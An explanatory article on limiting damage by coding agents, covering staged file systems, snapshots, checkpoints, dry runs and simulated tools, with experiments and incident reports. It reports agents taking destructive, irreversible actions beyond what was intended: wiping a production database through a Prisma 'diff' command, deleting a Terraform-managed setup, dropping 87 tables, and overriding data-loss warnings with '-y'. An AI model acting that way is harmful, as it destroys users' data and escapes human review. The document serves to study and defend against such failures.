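Suppose the agent is working on the online shop's phone number column. It adds a line to `models.py`, deletes `old_export.py` and renames `helpers.py` to `phone.py`.

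| Action | What the agent sees | What is on the real disk | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit `models.py` | The file with the new line | The original file | One line added |
| Delete `old_export.py` | No such file | The original file | One file deleted |
| Rename `helpers.py` | Only `phone.py` | Only `helpers.py` | One file renamed, or one deleted and one added |

The holding area needs only a changed copy of `models.py` and a few notes about the other two files. When the agent lists the folder, the system combines the real files with these changes. If the reviewer rejects the work, the system empties the holding area. If the reviewer accepts it, the system makes the same three changes on the real disk.

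Copy-on-write does nothing about reading, so the agent can still disclose passwords unless a separate rule blocks it.

### just-bash keeps the changes in memory

The software package *just-bash* gives an agent a simulated shell. Its overlay option reads files from the real project and keeps all writes in the computer's memory. Vercel's *In-Memory Implementation*, a lesson for developers building agents, shows an agent creating a file called `scratch.txt`. The agent can read the file afterwards, but it never appears on the real disk.

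Socket's page for the *just-bash* package, which covers a version from June 2026, lists about 704,000 downloads a week, though automated builds probably account for many of them.

The command-line version of just-bash discards the agent's changes as soon as the command finishes, so it suits searches and experiments but not work that has to be kept. A harness that includes just-bash as a library can instead keep the same overlay for a whole session, so later commands can read the files that earlier ones wrote. The harness can then copy the finished files out before it closes the overlay, but its programmers have to build the review step themselves.

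The just-bash package also has a read-write option that saves directly to the real disk, so a product that uses just-bash may or may not hold back edits.

The just-bash shell also replaces the usual programs with TypeScript versions. It has `cat`, `grep`, `rm` and dozens of others, but no `git`, `npm` or `pip`. The agent in the shop example could edit `models.py`, but it couldn't install the phone number package in the normal way. Vercel warns that the simulated `grep` may give slightly different output from the real one.

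All of this runs inside the harness's process, without a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) around it. According to the documentation, this adds risk, and the package is beta software. A bug in the package could let an agent reach the real disk.

### OverlayFS lets real programs run

Linux has a copy-on-write file system called OverlayFS, which is separate from just-bash's overlay. Any ordinary program can run on top of OverlayFS, so the agent can install packages and run the shop's real tests.

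As Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, OverlayFS combines a lower folder, here the real project, with an upper folder that receives the changes, and programs see the two as one merged folder. When a program opens `models.py` for writing, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper folder, and the edit goes into the copy. When the agent deletes `old_export.py`, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper folder, which hides the original from the merged view.

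Renaming a file is less efficient. Zhong and colleagues point out that OverlayFS copies all of `helpers.py` to the upper folder under its new name and leaves a whiteout for the old one. Copying is quick for a small script but slow for a large data file. Anyone who looks through the upper folder will also find an apparently new file and a deletion, with nothing to connect the two.

OverlayFS was not built for reviewing an agent's work, and it has two other drawbacks for this purpose:

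- Nobody may change the lower folder while the overlay is in use. Brown warns that the results are undefined, although they won't include a crash. A developer who keeps editing the real project while the agent works would break this rule.
- The upper folder holds only the combined result of everything the agent did. To undo one command out of twenty, the harness must start a new layer after each command, and every extra layer slows down the search for files.

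In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS could not go beyond about 50 such layers because the command that sets them up became too long.

### How YoloFS stages changes and takes snapshots

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, a Linux file system, to fix these problems. It sits between the agent and the entire real disk, so it also catches changes outside the project folder. A small addition to the harness sends every shell command through YoloFS, and the command can't reach the real files any other way.

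YoloFS stores the contents of changed files separately from their names. It keeps the contents in numbered files and uses a map to track where each path's contents currently are, which may be in a numbered file, in a file on the real disk or nowhere. Renaming `helpers.py` changes only the map, so renaming even a huge file takes almost no time.

Each change to the map also adds a line to a journal. If one script made all three of the shop's changes, the journal would look roughly like this:

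```text
stage     models.py       -> numbered file 1   (before: real models.py)
delete    old_export.py                        (before: real old_export.py)
rename    helpers.py      -> phone.py          (before: real helpers.py)
snapshot  1
```

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. It takes the snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. If the agent edits `models.py` again, YoloFS writes to a new numbered file and keeps the old one.

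An agent that notices a mistake can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS rebuilds the map from the journal and switches to it. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the user can inspect what went wrong and the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake.

At the end of the session, the user sees the overall difference from the real disk. The user, but not the agent, can then apply it, discard it or leave it for later. Zhong and colleagues leave it to other tools to resolve conflicting edits, so if two agents both change `models.py`, someone would still need to merge their work.

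For reads, which staging can't reverse, YoloFS has permission rules. The user can set each file or folder to one of five levels:

| Rule | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | Yes |
| Write-ask | Yes | After the user agrees |
| Read-only | Yes | No |
| Ask | After the user agrees | After the user agrees |
| Deny | No | No |

A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a file or subfolder has its own rule. When a program needs permission, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user its name and the path. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can save an answer as a lasting rule without restarting the agent, whereas changing which folders a Docker container can reach requires recreating it.

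YoloFS adds little delay. Reading and writing a large file took within 2% of the time it took on an ordinary Linux file system. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary system until the end, when it needed an extra 3.5 seconds to apply changes to more than 100,000 files. The number of files may be a bigger problem, because nobody can review a list that long. A reviewer would have to filter out the files that the build generated, and damage could be hidden among them.

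### Did agents notice the damage?

Claude Code caused damage in 10 of the 11 tasks where a routine command had a hidden effect. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the tasks with YoloFS, the same version of Claude Code, running the same model, noticed the damage and undid it in 8, without any hint to look for anything unusual.

In one task, a code formatter rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent saw the list of changes, returned to the previous snapshot and only then read the formatter's script, which it judged to be destructive. In another task, the agent ran a compiled tool that was supposed to check code for errors. It didn't have the tool's source code, so it had no practical way to read it first. The tool deleted two files. The agent found this odd for an error checker and returned to the previous snapshot.

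In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script replaced two settings files with default values, which the agent considered safe.
- A tool for repairing settings reset them, and the agent took the new values for the repair.

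The real files were unharmed in all 11 tasks because YoloFS had only staged the changes. But in the last three, the outcome depends on whether a user reads the list of changes and disagrees with the agent. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often that would happen. The projects were also tiny, which kept the list short.

Failures fell from 10 to 3 with the same model, a drop too large to dismiss even though there were only eleven tasks. The agent could evidently recognize most of this damage once it received a list of changed files.

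The 112 single-operation tasks tested whether YoloFS interferes with the agent's work. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Files inside the project caused no interruptions, because the user could still reject any change later.

Codex had the same average and completed every task, but its sandbox lets it write to the project, so its edits change the real files immediately. The test program approved every request automatically, so these figures measure how often a user must answer, but not the quality of the answers.

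### Yan's snapshots and the exit code

YoloFS requires a special file system. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tried something much simpler, which borrows the idea of a transaction from databases: a command should either succeed completely or leave no trace. The procedure is short enough to give in full:

```text
classify the command as safe, unsafe or uncertain
if unsafe:  block it
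if safe:    run it without a snapshot
if uncertain:
    copy the project folder
    run the command
    if the exit code is not 0:  restore the copy and report an error
    if the exit code is 0:      delete the copy and keep the changes
```

Commands such as `ls`, which only lists files, count as safe, while wiping the disk counts as unsafe. Most useful work, including installing a package, counts as uncertain.

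The exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes. By convention, 0 means that the program ran without an error, whether or not running it was a good idea. Suppose the shop's agent means to delete the folder `migrations_old` but types `rm -r migrations`. The command deletes the wrong folder and returns 0, so Yan's system deletes the only copy that could have reversed the mistake.

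The rule can also undo changes it should keep. A test program normally returns a non-zero code when a test fails, even though it was run to find failures. Yan's system would then restore the folder and remove any report the tests had written there.

Yan reports that the system restored the folder in all 20 attempts that involved a failure and kept the changes in all 20 valid ones. These results show that the code follows the rule, but they don't test whether the rule is adequate, because no category covers a command that succeeds and does damage, as many did in the 290 reports.

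A better rule would be to keep the snapshot until someone has compared the changes with the request. YoloFS does this. The same rule could work with Yan's simple copies, though they would take up more disk space.

The stated cost of the system is also wrong. Yan gives an overhead of 14.5%, but installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 seconds with it:

$$\frac{6.51 - 4.69}{4.69} = \frac{1.82}{4.69} \approx 0.39$$

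The overhead is therefore about 39%. An extra 1.82 seconds would be 14.5% only if the installation normally took about 12.6 seconds.

The percentage overhead is not very informative here, because most of the 1.82 seconds went on copying a 250-megabyte folder, which takes the same time whatever the command. For an edit that takes a tenth of a second, the overhead would be about 1,800%. A project ten times as large would probably add about 18 seconds to every uncertain command. Copy-on-write avoids most of this delay, and Yan suggests using the snapshots built into the ZFS file system in future versions.

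### Restoring files while programs keep running

YoloFS and Yan's system restore files but not running programs. Suppose the shop's agent has started a test copy of the website, which loaded the new `models.py` into memory. The agent then returns to an earlier snapshot. The disk now holds the old `models.py`, but the website is still running the new code. Unless the agent restarts the site, its tests will run against code that is no longer in the project.

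Restoring a program without its files is just as bad, because the program may expect files that have since changed or disappeared. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeltaBox* that a system should therefore save and restore files and programs together.

A simple solution is to restart everything and repeat the agent's earlier commands until the programs are back in their previous state. Dong and colleagues found that this took 14.2 seconds on average, almost all of it spent on restarting and repeating. Alternatively, a virtual-machine snapshot saves the machine's memory and disk, which keeps them consistent with each other but includes a lot of unchanged data.

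DeltaBox saves only the changes. It works in these steps:

1. It waits until the agent has finished an action, so that no program is halfway through writing a file.
2. It freezes the layer that holds the latest file changes and puts an empty one on top, much as OverlayFS would, but without having to restart the programs that use the files.
3. It makes a paused duplicate of the running program. The duplicate shares the original's memory through copy-on-write, so it takes little time to create.
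4. In the background, it also writes the program's state to disk, in case it later has to remove the duplicate to free memory.

To return to an earlier state, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches to the earlier file layers and starts a new program from the paused copy. It sends the new program no commands until both the files and the memory are in place.

The researchers compared the systems using recordings of an agent trying to fix bugs in real software. E2B and CubeSandbox are services that run agents in virtual machines, and Firecracker is a widely used program for creating them. All figures are averages in milliseconds.

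| System | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Project files and the agent's programs | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| Firecracker, with separate disk snapshots | The virtual machine | 647.9 | 2,568 |
| CubeSandbox | The virtual machine | 839.8 | 643.9 |
| E2B | The virtual machine | 1,072 | 424.7 |

DeltaBox took 9.29 milliseconds to restore the program's state when it had to load it from disk. Saving never delayed the agent, because DeltaBox did it while the agent was waiting for the model's next reply.

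These differences matter most when an agent explores many solutions and keeps returning to earlier points, which is the use the researchers had in mind. In that kind of search, saving and restoring took up 41.5% of E2B's total running time and 1–2% of DeltaBox's. A developer undoing one bad command would hardly notice the difference between two milliseconds and half a second.

For that developer, what the snapshot includes matters more than its speed. DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the project's repository, so it can't restore a settings file that the agent damaged in the home directory. A snapshot of the virtual machine's whole disk can restore it if the file is inside the machine. Neither can take back a request that the agent sent to the shop's production database.

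### Checkpoints in current coding tools

Many coding tools have a simpler undo feature, usually called checkpoints. The agent works on the real files, and the tool keeps earlier versions so the user can go back. Claude Code, for example, creates a checkpoint at each user prompt. It keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints and normally deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

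Most of these features save a file only when the agent changes it with a built-in editing tool. Anthropic, Kiro (Amazon's coding tool) and Tabnine warn in their documentation that checkpoints don't cover changes made by shell commands. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* gives a similar warning about the editor's list of changes awaiting review. A user who accepts every change on that list may never see the changes a script made.

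Other tools save more. GitHub says the rewind feature in Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, restores the whole workspace. Docker's *Snapshots* and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describe features that also record the state of the project's files, no matter which program changed them.

| Tool | Does undo cover shell commands? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, unless an editing tool has also changed the same file | Leaves out most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) and skips linked files |
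| Kiro | No | Leaves out changes by MCP tools, and can erase the user's later edits to a file |
| Tabnine | No | Makes no checkpoints when the user has turned off approval |
| Copilot CLI | Yes, in the workspace | Also reverses the user's own edits and deletes all newer files |
| Docker Agent | Yes, in the working folder | Is off by default, needs a Git repository, and skips ignored files and new files over 2 MiB |
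| Replit | Yes, for project files | Leaves the database as it is unless the user selects it, and never restores the production database automatically |

The failure to undo changes made by shell commands is a serious gap because agents do much of their work in the shell, and a partial undo can leave the project in a state it was never in. Suppose the shop's agent edits `models.py` with its editing tool and then runs a shell command that generates the migration file. If the user goes back to the earlier checkpoint, Claude Code restores `models.py` but leaves the new migration in the folder. The next deployment could then add a column that the shop's code doesn't use.

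Restoring everything can also erase the developer's own work. If the developer spent the last half hour fixing another page in the same folder, Copilot CLI's rewind would remove those fixes along with the agent's changes, because it can't determine which changes the developer wants to keep. YoloFS keeps the two sets of changes separate by sending only the agent's commands through its holding area.

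Tabnine makes its checkpoint while it waits for approval, so it makes none when it runs without approval prompts. Users most need a way to reverse changes in this mode, because nobody checks the agent's actions beforehand.

Undo can also depend on where the agent runs. Cursor stores its checkpoints on the user's machine. A user on Cursor's forum couldn't find the restore button and learned that it doesn't appear for cloud sessions, because the agent changes files on a remote machine (*Restore Checkpoint not an option*).

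Replit's checkpoints include the database, but the rollback button can restore only the development copy. Recovering production records lost in an accident like Jason Lemkin's takes a separate procedure.

### Why Git is not enough

Several of these tools advise users to rely on Git for permanent history. Git is good at this, and it can easily restore a source file if the developer has recorded a recent version. As protection against an agent, however, it has several gaps:

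- It can't restore work that nobody has recorded yet, such as the morning's edits.
- It leaves out files that the project tells it to ignore. These often include large data files and the `.env` file, which may hold the only copy of some settings.
- It doesn't cover anything outside the repository, such as the user's documents or the shell's configuration.
- It keeps its history in the `.git` folder, where an agent with a shell can delete it, as in the loss of the 48,000 files.

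Recording every file on the disk with Git would close some of these gaps, but Zhong and colleagues explain that this would be slow because Git searches through the folders to find changes, then has to process and store each changed file. A file system handles every write anyway, so it can note each change as it happens.

Docker Agent keeps its snapshots in a hidden Git repository outside the project, so they survive if the agent deletes the project's `.git` folder. But the hidden repository is on the same disk, and an agent with the user's full access could probably delete it too.

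A copy on another machine is safer than a local one. Before a long session, the developer can commit the current work to Git and push it to a remote repository. The copy only helps if the agent can't damage it, so the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to delete the remote repository or overwrite its history.

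## When does a dry run change something real?

Holding areas and snapshots protect files, but not a database or cloud service on another company's machines. Developers often use a dry run for those. The tool reports what the command would do, and the agent or its user decides whether to run it.

The tool's programmers decide what a dry run does, and some dry runs do more than read. In July 2026, a coding agent erased a live database with a command meant to compare two versions of a database's structure.

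### Three ways to predict a change

A tool can do a dry run by comparing two descriptions of a system offline, querying the live system without writing to it, or making the change on a disposable copy. The table applies each method to the online shop's new phone number column.

| Method | What the tool does | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare descriptions offline | Compares the old and new lists of columns in the project's files | The commands that the migration needs | Anything in the real database that the files don't record |
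| Query the live system | Looks up which columns the production database has now | A phone column that someone has already added by hand | Errors that appear only when the migration runs |
| Use a disposable copy | Runs the real migration on the copy | Those errors, and roughly how long the migration takes | Anything that differs between the copy and production, such as customers using the site |

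More realistic predictions generally need more access. An offline comparison needs no password, so it can't harm the database. A query needs a login, though a read-only one is often enough. A trial on a copy of the database needs permission to write to the copy and usually to wipe it, and a wrong address can send those commands to the real system.

A trial on a copy of the shop's database can also miss problems if the copy lacks the original's data. For example, making phone numbers compulsory would work on an empty copy but could fail on the original if some customers have no number on file. A copy that includes the customer records would reveal the problem, but it would also contain every customer's address, so it needs the same protection as the original.

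### Git, Terraform and Kubernetes

`git apply --check` tests whether a patch would apply to the files on disk, without changing them. It doesn't run the code, so it will pass a patch that applies cleanly but breaks an online shop's checkout page.

HashiCorp's Terraform builds and changes cloud infrastructure to match a set of configuration files. According to the company's *terraform plan command*, the command reads the current state of the servers and other resources that Terraform manages, compares it with the configuration, and lists the actions that would make the two match, without carrying them out.

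The list can reveal damage that isn't obvious from the configuration. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user changes one input value, and the plan reads "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Terraform can't update that kind of resource in place, so it has to destroy the old one and create another. The resource in the tutorial is a randomly generated name, so nothing is lost, but replacing a database this way could delete all its data.

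A Terraform plan can also be incomplete. Some values are marked "known after apply", such as the ID of a server that doesn't exist yet. A user can speed up planning by turning off the check of the live system, but the plan then ignores any changes made outside Terraform.

Terraform also relies on a state file, its record of what it has built. Without that file, it plans to create everything, even if it already exists. A developer named Grigorev kept this file on his own machine. After Claude Code deleted his production setup, including a database with 2.5 years of records, he moved the file to remote storage. Tom's Hardware reports that he has also stopped the agent from running Terraform commands and now reviews every plan himself.

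Even a harmless Terraform plan can expose secrets if the user saves it to a file. The file contains the plan's passwords and other sensitive values in plain text, including those that Terraform hides on the screen. An agent that adds the file to a shared repository discloses those values.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines, can process most of a real request as a dry run. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide from the Kubernetes-based project Knative, explains that the server fills in default values and checks the request against its rules but doesn't save the result. No programs start, so a request to run an application that crashes on startup can still pass. Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that can do a dry run can also make the real request.

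Before accepting a request, the server may also call admission webhooks, which are outside programs that can approve, reject or change it. Suppose the shop has a webhook that reserves a network address for each new application. A dry run could then reserve a real address for an application that nobody starts.

Kubernetes deals with this by making the webhook's programmers declare its side effects. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, `None` means the webhook has no side effects, and `NoneOnDryRun` means it skips them during a dry run. If a webhook has neither declaration, the server doesn't call it and the dry run fails.

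One user ran into this rule after upgrading software from the search company Elastic. In the forum thread *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, the user reports that the server rejected a dry run and that the webhook's side effects were still set to `Unknown`. The rejection was inconvenient, but much better than a dry run that might have changed something real.

The server can't verify the declaration, just as a harness can't verify MCP's read-only label. A webhook with the value `None` may still change something if its programmers made a mistake. *KEP-576*, the design proposal for dry runs in Kubernetes, lists several built-in checks that could also have side effects, including the one that enforces resource limits.

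### Between the plan and the change

A dry run describes the system at one moment, but the real command runs later. Suppose a dry run on Monday shows that a table called `old_orders` is empty, and the developer approves deleting it. Overnight, an old version of the shop's app saves forty orders in that table. If the agent deletes the table on Tuesday, it deletes those orders too.

HashiCorp warns about this gap and advises users to check the final plan again before applying it. Users can also save the plan to a file. Terraform then carries out only the actions in that file, using the configuration as it was when the user saved the plan. If an agent edits the configuration after a person approves the plan, the edit doesn't affect that run.

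Saving a plan fixes its actions, but their consequences can still change before the plan is applied. Deleting the table `old_orders` is the same action whether the table is empty or holds forty orders. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was saved, but new orders in a table don't change the state file.

Terraform also applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, because the feature is mainly for automated deployments. An agent that can run both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` can therefore change the infrastructure before anyone reads the plan. The developer can prevent this by giving the agent only a login that can read the infrastructure but not change it.

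Repeating the check just before making the change also narrows the gap. `git apply` tests the whole patch against the current files and, by default, changes none of them if any part doesn't fit. This is easier for a few local files than for a database that customers are using.

### How a comparison erased a live database

Prisma is a database toolkit that writes and runs migrations, which are scripts that each change the database structure left by the one before. To find out what structure a project's migrations produce together, Prisma 7 and earlier versions run them all in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database, and inspect the result.

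Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database automatically. Prisma's documentation explains that some cloud hosts don't allow this, so their customers have to create one and supply its address. Prisma wipes the database at that address before it replays the migrations, so that nothing left over from an earlier run affects the result.

In late July 2026, a developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website, according to Antipov's account, which is based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, directly to the site's production database, hosted by Supabase. The agent could run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content without asking.

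The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production address as the address of the shadow database. The exact command probably resembled the one in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026), a Railway forum thread about the same mistake two months earlier. With placeholders for the folder and file names, that command was:

```text
prisma migrate diff
    --from-migrations MIGRATION_FOLDER
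    --to-schema-datamodel DESCRIPTION_FILE
    --shadow-database-url "$DATABASE_URL"
```

Prisma dropped all 22 tables and started to rebuild them from the project's migration folder, which was out of date. The folder did not include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two disappeared. The site lost its users, reviews and likes, along with nearly 130 entries about software tools.

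A few minutes later, after routine progress messages, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage, and then that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer had backups and other copies of some of the data, and recovered or rebuilt most of the content. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the incident to July 28.

The details come from the developer, but the mechanism is credible because Prisma's documentation describes it and other people have reported the same accident. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, azarapersi describes running the command by hand and ending up with no tables. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim reports that all 37 tables were still there with the correct structure but were empty, so checking only the list of tables would not have revealed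 the loss.

The danger isn't obvious from the name `migrate diff`. "Diff" is the usual programming term for a comparison, and Prisma's reference page describes the command as comparing two database structures and outputting the migration between them. Often that is all it does. The command needs a shadow database only when one side of the comparison is a folder of migrations, not when both structures come from ordinary description files.

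An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the command above shows the address only as `$DATABASE_URL`, the name of a setting. To see the danger, a reviewer would have to know that the setting held the production address and that Prisma wipes the database given as the shadow.

*ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a safeguard against agents that Prisma had already added. When Prisma detects that Claude Code, Cursor or one of several other agents is running it, it requires explicit confirmation before `migrate reset`. But that command is openly destructive, and an agent looking for a comparison would have no reason to use it.

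Prisma 7 removed the `--shadow-database-url` option, so the developer was probably using an older version. But Prisma 7 still reads the shadow database's address from its configuration file, and its documentation warns that using the production address there might delete all the data.

### Does Prisma's redesign solve the problem?

Prisma replied within days. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames these losses on the tools rather than the agents and presents Prisma 8 as the solution. Hartington (2026) had already described the new approach in March, in *Rethinking Database Migrations*, so the company didn't design it in response to this incident. Both posts come from a vendor promoting its own product, but many of Madden's claims are specific enough to check against Prisma 8's documentation.

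The first change is offline planning. Prisma 8 keeps a description of the database, called the contract, and plans a migration by comparing two versions of it. Prisma's *How migrations work* confirms that the planning command reads only files. It uses no shadow database, so nobody can repeat the July accident by entering the wrong address for one. But the command doesn't detect a column that someone has added to production by hand, and the first time a user runs it in a project, it plans as if the database were empty.

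The second change is a marker in the database that records which contract version the database matches. Each migration requires a specific starting version, so, according to Madden, a migration aimed at the wrong database stops before it changes anything.

That is true of a database from another project, but the marker identifies only a version. Suppose the shop's test copy and production database are both at version 41, and the agent means to try version 42 on the test copy. If the address leads to production, the marker matches and the migration runs there. It would probably run even if production were still at version 39, because Prisma's `db migrate` command reads the marker and then applies every migration needed to catch up.

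Prisma 8's `db update` command, which is meant for development databases, stops if a change would destroy data and lists the operations responsible. The `-y` option approves only the operations in the current plan, whereas the older `--accept-data-loss` option approved any data loss the command caused.

This is an improvement, but an agent can add `-y` without anyone reading the list. Madden explains that agents often override warnings because the error message names the option for doing so. Madden cites a case in which an agent dropped 87 tables after a request about a single field.

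`db migrate`, the command for production databases, is less strict. It runs destructive operations without asking, although Prisma prints a warning when it writes the migration and again after running it. Each operation in a migration is labeled with a class such as "additive" or "destructive", and Madden writes that this prevents a destructive change to the structure from going unnoticed. But according to the documentation, anyone who writes an operation in raw SQL chooses its class, so an agent could label a deletion "additive" by mistake, and a reviewer who relied on the label would miss it.

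The fourth proposal is to test a migration on a copy of the database. In July 2026, Madden described a forthcoming service called the Migration Runner, which would copy the production database, apply the migration to the copy and report the result. It could also back up the production database and run the migration there. The agent would have a token for requesting migrations but no database login.

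This would be the most informative of the four, because it would test the migration on real data. Madden goes too far in writing that users would know "with certainty" whether a migration was safe. If a migration deleted the customers' addresses from the copy, the report would still show a success. No customers use the copy, so it also wouldn't show whether the migration would block their orders.

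The token would need limits too. PocketOS lost its database through a token that its staff thought was only for internet domains. If the shop's agent could use its token to request a production migration as well as a trial, it could do damage even without a database login.

Prisma 8 doesn't protect everyone, either, because it doesn't support MySQL, a popular database. Projects that use MySQL have to stay on an older version of Prisma or choose another tool.

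### Was the tool or the access at fault?

The opposing view is that the developer should never have given the agent a login that could change the production database. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, recommends read-only credentials by default and a test copy for the agent to work on. Antipov also puts much of the blame on the agent's access, which let it run dangerous commands in production without isolation or manual approval. Secure.com also has a product to sell, but its advice is sound, because Prisma could not have dropped the tables with a read-only login.

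Madden accepts part of this, calling it bad practice to share production credentials with an agent and conceding that no tool can stop a program that has them from connecting directly to the database. An agent using Prisma 8 could still bypass it and send its own command to drop every table.

Limiting the login is the stronger protection, but the tool's design still matters because someone must eventually use a more powerful login to run the migration on production. The accident on azarapersi's database shows that a person with that login can make the same mistake as an agent.

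Secure.com and Antipov also recommend a dry run before any risky command. That advice would not have been enough here, because the command that wiped the database was itself a way to preview changes. A developer can test an unfamiliar preview command by running it with a read-only database login first. A command that only reads the database should still work. With that login, `migrate diff` would have failed with a permission error instead of wiping the tables.

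## How closely do simulated tools match real ones?

A tool has a dry run only if its programmers have built one, and some dry runs can themselves do damage, as in the Prisma incident. A harness can avoid both problems by replacing the tool with a stand-in, so the real program never runs. The agent then has to rely on whatever the stand-in returns.

Some simulated tools are ordinary programs written to do the same job as the original, such as just-bash's versions of the Unix commands. They follow fixed rules, so developers can test them against the originals, but someone has to write them first. Other simulated tools are language models that read the agent's command and write a plausible reply. A language model can imitate almost any tool immediately, but it may make up the result.

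### What a reimplemented shell can't do

The simulated shell in *just-bash* keeps files from one call to the next but resets environment variables, functions and the working directory. If an agent enters the `migrations` folder in one call and lists files in the next, it gets the files in the starting folder. An ordinary terminal session would have stayed in `migrations`.

Python and JavaScript are off unless the developer turns them on, and `curl`, which fetches web pages, is unavailable until the developer allows network access. The documentation recommends a full virtual machine for anything that needs to run arbitrary programs.

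In the online shop's case, the agent couldn't install the phone number package, so it couldn't run the real tests, which need that package and a PostgreSQL database.

The agent could try the migration in just-bash's version of SQLite, a small database program, but SQLite accepts some commands that PostgreSQL rejects. If the agent wrote the column's type as `txt` instead of `text`, SQLite would add the column anyway, and the migration would fail only when someone ran it on PostgreSQL.

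A missing program produces an error message, but other differences can go unnoticed. Vercel warns that some of an agent's tools will "quietly fail" after a switch to just-bash because they depend on something about the real machine. If the simulated `grep`, which searches files for text, handled a pattern differently from the real one and found nothing, the agent might conclude that no other file used the customer table. Developers can look for such differences by running the same task in both shells, as in Vercel's lesson.

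### ToolEmu and invented results

Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu in 2023 to find dangerous behavior in agents without building a real test environment for each tool. GPT-4 simulated the tools by writing a result for each of the agent's calls. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu covered 311 tools in 36 toolkits and had 144 test cases. Testing took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for real sandboxes.

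*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu's test instructions are harmless but leave out something important. ToolEmu also has an adversarial mode, which sets up conditions where a careless assumption would cause harm. For example, if a user asked an agent to clear out old exports, the simulator could put the only copy of a financial report in the same folder.

ToolEmu found failures in simulation, and human judges considered 68.8% of them realistic. The other 31.2% is the share of its alarms that were false, though the survey calls it a false positive rate. This figure doesn't measure how often a safe agent sets off an alarm or how many dangerous actions ToolEmu missed.

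*AgentGuard* (2025) objects that some of ToolEmu's tools don't exist and that its validation relied on human votes instead of real execution. The second objection is more serious, because a person reading a transcript can judge whether a result is plausible but not whether a particular machine would have produced it.

### Checking simulations against real results

Later studies compared simulated results with real ones. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team recorded agents working in real environments and asked language models to predict what the environment returned at various points. Another model then scored each prediction against the real result. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score for terminal sessions, 59 out of 100, and the team's own simulator had the best score for software engineering, 68.

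These scores average ratings on five qualities, so 59 doesn't mean that 59% of the replies were correct. The predictions scored highest on format and consistency and lowest on factual accuracy. The scoring required only a plausible answer for facts the simulator couldn't know, such as the exact version of an installed program. The shop's developer, however, needs the real version to find out whether the new package conflicts with an old one.

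A simulator also has to keep track of what each command changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could predict a tool's reply and its changes to the data, given the tool's source code, the data and the call. The models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. With five or more changes, GPT-5.4 was right in 12% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in under 3%.

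The reply was often correct even when the data was wrong. For four of the models, this happened in 50–64% of the failures involving three or more changes. An agent would have no sign that anything was wrong until a later command used the bad data.

However, the test was so strict that a single wrong timestamp counted as a failure, even though no model can infer exactly when the real tool ran. The models also ran without extended reasoning in the main comparison, so the low figures partly reflect the setup.

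In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) examined a riskier use, in which an agent uses a simulator to predict what a script will do and then decides whether to run it for real. They tested a small version of the Qwen team's simulator and a simulator from Meta on 700 scripts designed to be hard to predict. They also ran every script in a real sandbox, with limits on time and memory. The table shows how often each simulator correctly predicted the exit code.

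| What happened in the real sandbox | Scripts | Qwen's simulator correct | Meta's simulator correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished without an error | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Ended with an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |
| All scripts | 700 | 91% | 77% |

Always predicting success would have been right for 612 of the 700 scripts, or 87%, so the 91% is only a small improvement. Meta's simulator scored below 87%. Both simulators were least accurate on the scripts that failed, which a safety check most needs to catch. In predicting the exact text each script printed, they were right 48% and 23% of the time.

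Better models would probably improve on these results, since both simulators are small and the scripts were deliberately difficult. But some results depend on information that no model could work out from the script. For example, one script checked the state of a network connection called `eth0`. Both simulators reported that it was up, but the sandbox had no connection of that name.

### Giving the simulator real information

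One remedy is to write the simulator as code and give it the real system's data. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, and compared the results with 50 real interactions, half of them failures. A baseline simulator returned generic error messages, while the code-based tools reproduced the server's specific error codes. Agents often use error messages to decide what to do next, so an agent that sees only "request failed" might try again when "permission denied" would have shown it that retrying was pointless.

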